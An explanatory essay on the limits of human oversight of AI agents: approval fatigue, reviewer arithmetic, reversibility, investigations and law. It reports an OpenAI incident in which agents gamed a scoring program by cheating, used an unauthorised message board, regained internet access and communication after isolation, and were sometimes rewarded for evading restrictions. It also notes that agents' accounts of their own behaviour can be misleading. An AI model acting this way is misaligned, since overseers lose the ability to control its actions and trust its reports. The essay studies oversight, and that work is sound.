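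In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". Agents ask for permission so often that people stop reading what they approve, a problem researchers call approval fatigue. People who no longer do the work gradually lose the skills they need to judge it. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called a similar effect an irony of automation, because operators get less practice as machines improve but still have to take over in the hardest cases. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced programmers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests.

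Mitchell and colleagues' paper reviews other people's research and reports no experiment of its own. Much of that research concerns older automation or chatbots, and they describe the evidence on agents as still emerging. The evidence that people pay less attention is stronger than the evidence of lasting harm to their abilities.

One reply is that people will adapt, as they learned how far to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine only gives people results to evaluate, while an agent asks them to authorise actions in a long plan. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents improve. Another reply is that agents could explain themselves better, which would help, but a tired reviewer may not read an explanation carefully, and a fluent explanation can make her trust a bad plan.

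Companies can have reviewers check fewer decisions more carefully. Suppose a screening program picks out the riskiest 1,000 of the 10,000 changes in the third case, including 25 of the 50 bad ones. With ten times as long for each change, reviewers might catch 80% of those 25. That is 20, the same number as before, but they would block only about 49 good changes instead of 498. The value of review rises from 15,025 to about 19,500. However, the other 25 bad changes never reach a person, so the company depends heavily on the screening program.

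Mitchell and colleagues recommend several measures that work even when a reviewer's judgement is slipping. Companies can rotate reviewers, make them take breaks and have them regularly do the work without AI. They can also prevent people from approving work if they benefit from its approval, and plant known mistakes to see whether reviewers catch them. If reviewers find 20 of 50 planted mistakes, the company can estimate that they catch 40% of mistakes, give or take about 14 percentage points. This estimate would probably be too high for a superhuman system, because people can plant only the kinds of mistake they can think of.

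### What overseers can still do well

A large capability gap between AI and people weakens people's ability to judge each output more than it weakens any other part of oversight. Setting goals, granting permissions and keeping actions reversible depend more on knowing what people want and what losses they could accept.

Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, propose a standard they call justified delegation, under which people should let an agent do more only where there is evidence that its authority has clear limits, that somebody will detect its failures, and that people can recover from them and stay in control. They warn against treating a takeover button as proof of control. In their review of work published up to August 2026, the evidence that agents can take more kinds of action was stronger than the evidence that people can verify the results or recover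 from failures. They chose representative studies and did not try to measure the whole field.

The OpenAI case shows how much the choice of goal can matter. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board during the attack. The agents rarely gave up, even when a task appeared impossible. An overseer doesn't need to understand hacking to tell an agent that it may report a task as impossible. But developers also have to train agents to follow such a rule, and OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around their restrictions.

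The damage an AI system's mistake can do depends largely on what the system is permitted to do. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out that even a system of limited ability can be hard to control if people use it very widely or connect it to important decisions.

Making actions reversible can do more good than reviewing them. In the third case, the better agent's 50 bad changes would cost 50,000 without review. Review cuts the total to about 35,000, including the cost of blocking good changes. If the company could undo 90% of the damage from each mistake, for example by restoring a backup, the total would fall to 5,000 plus the cost of keeping backups. Reviewing every change would then not be worthwhile, because each mistake would do only as much damage as in the second case. Some harm can't be undone, though. Hugging Face can replace stolen passwords,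 but it can't make the contents of a private repository secret again once someone has read them.

Stopping a system is also more valuable than the formula suggests when many mistakes have the same cause. Suppose a single flaw produces all 50 bad changes, one after another, and reviewers have a 40% chance of catching each. If they only block the changes they catch, about 30 get through. If they stop the agent and repair the flaw the first time they catch one, only one or two get through on average. This only works if they recognise the first mistake they catch as a sign of a wider problem, as OpenAI's on-call staff had the chance to do on 27 June.

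People can also investigate failures afterwards. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, a safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the incident. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026), the investigator from Redwood, says that about 1,200 agents used the unauthorised channel and spent days trying to make the scoring program accept their cheating. Three people could not have followed 1,200 agents in real time, but they could find the pattern afterwards in what the agents had written. This kind of investigation depends on agents leaving readable, accurate records of what they did, but Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that agents' accounts of their own behaviour can be misleading.

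METR now wants such investigations to go further. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. This would help them find out why an agent misbehaved and whether its successors are likely to do the same.

The law still focuses more on individual outputs. Gardhouse and colleagues consider the EU AI Act's oversight rules ill-suited to agents, because developers build agents to work largely without people. They also note that the Act does not necessarily class agents as high-risk, so its human oversight requirements may not apply to them at all.

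A capable agent may also get around its permissions. OpenAI gave many of its agents no internet access and no way to communicate, but they found both. After the security team repaired the system in early July, the agents regained both within days. People can set sensible limits for an agent whose reasoning they can't follow, but to enforce those limits, they have to find the gaps before the agent does. OpenAI has since promised stricter isolation, tighter restrictions on internet access and much more automated monitoring. These measures would have to improve as fast as the agents do.
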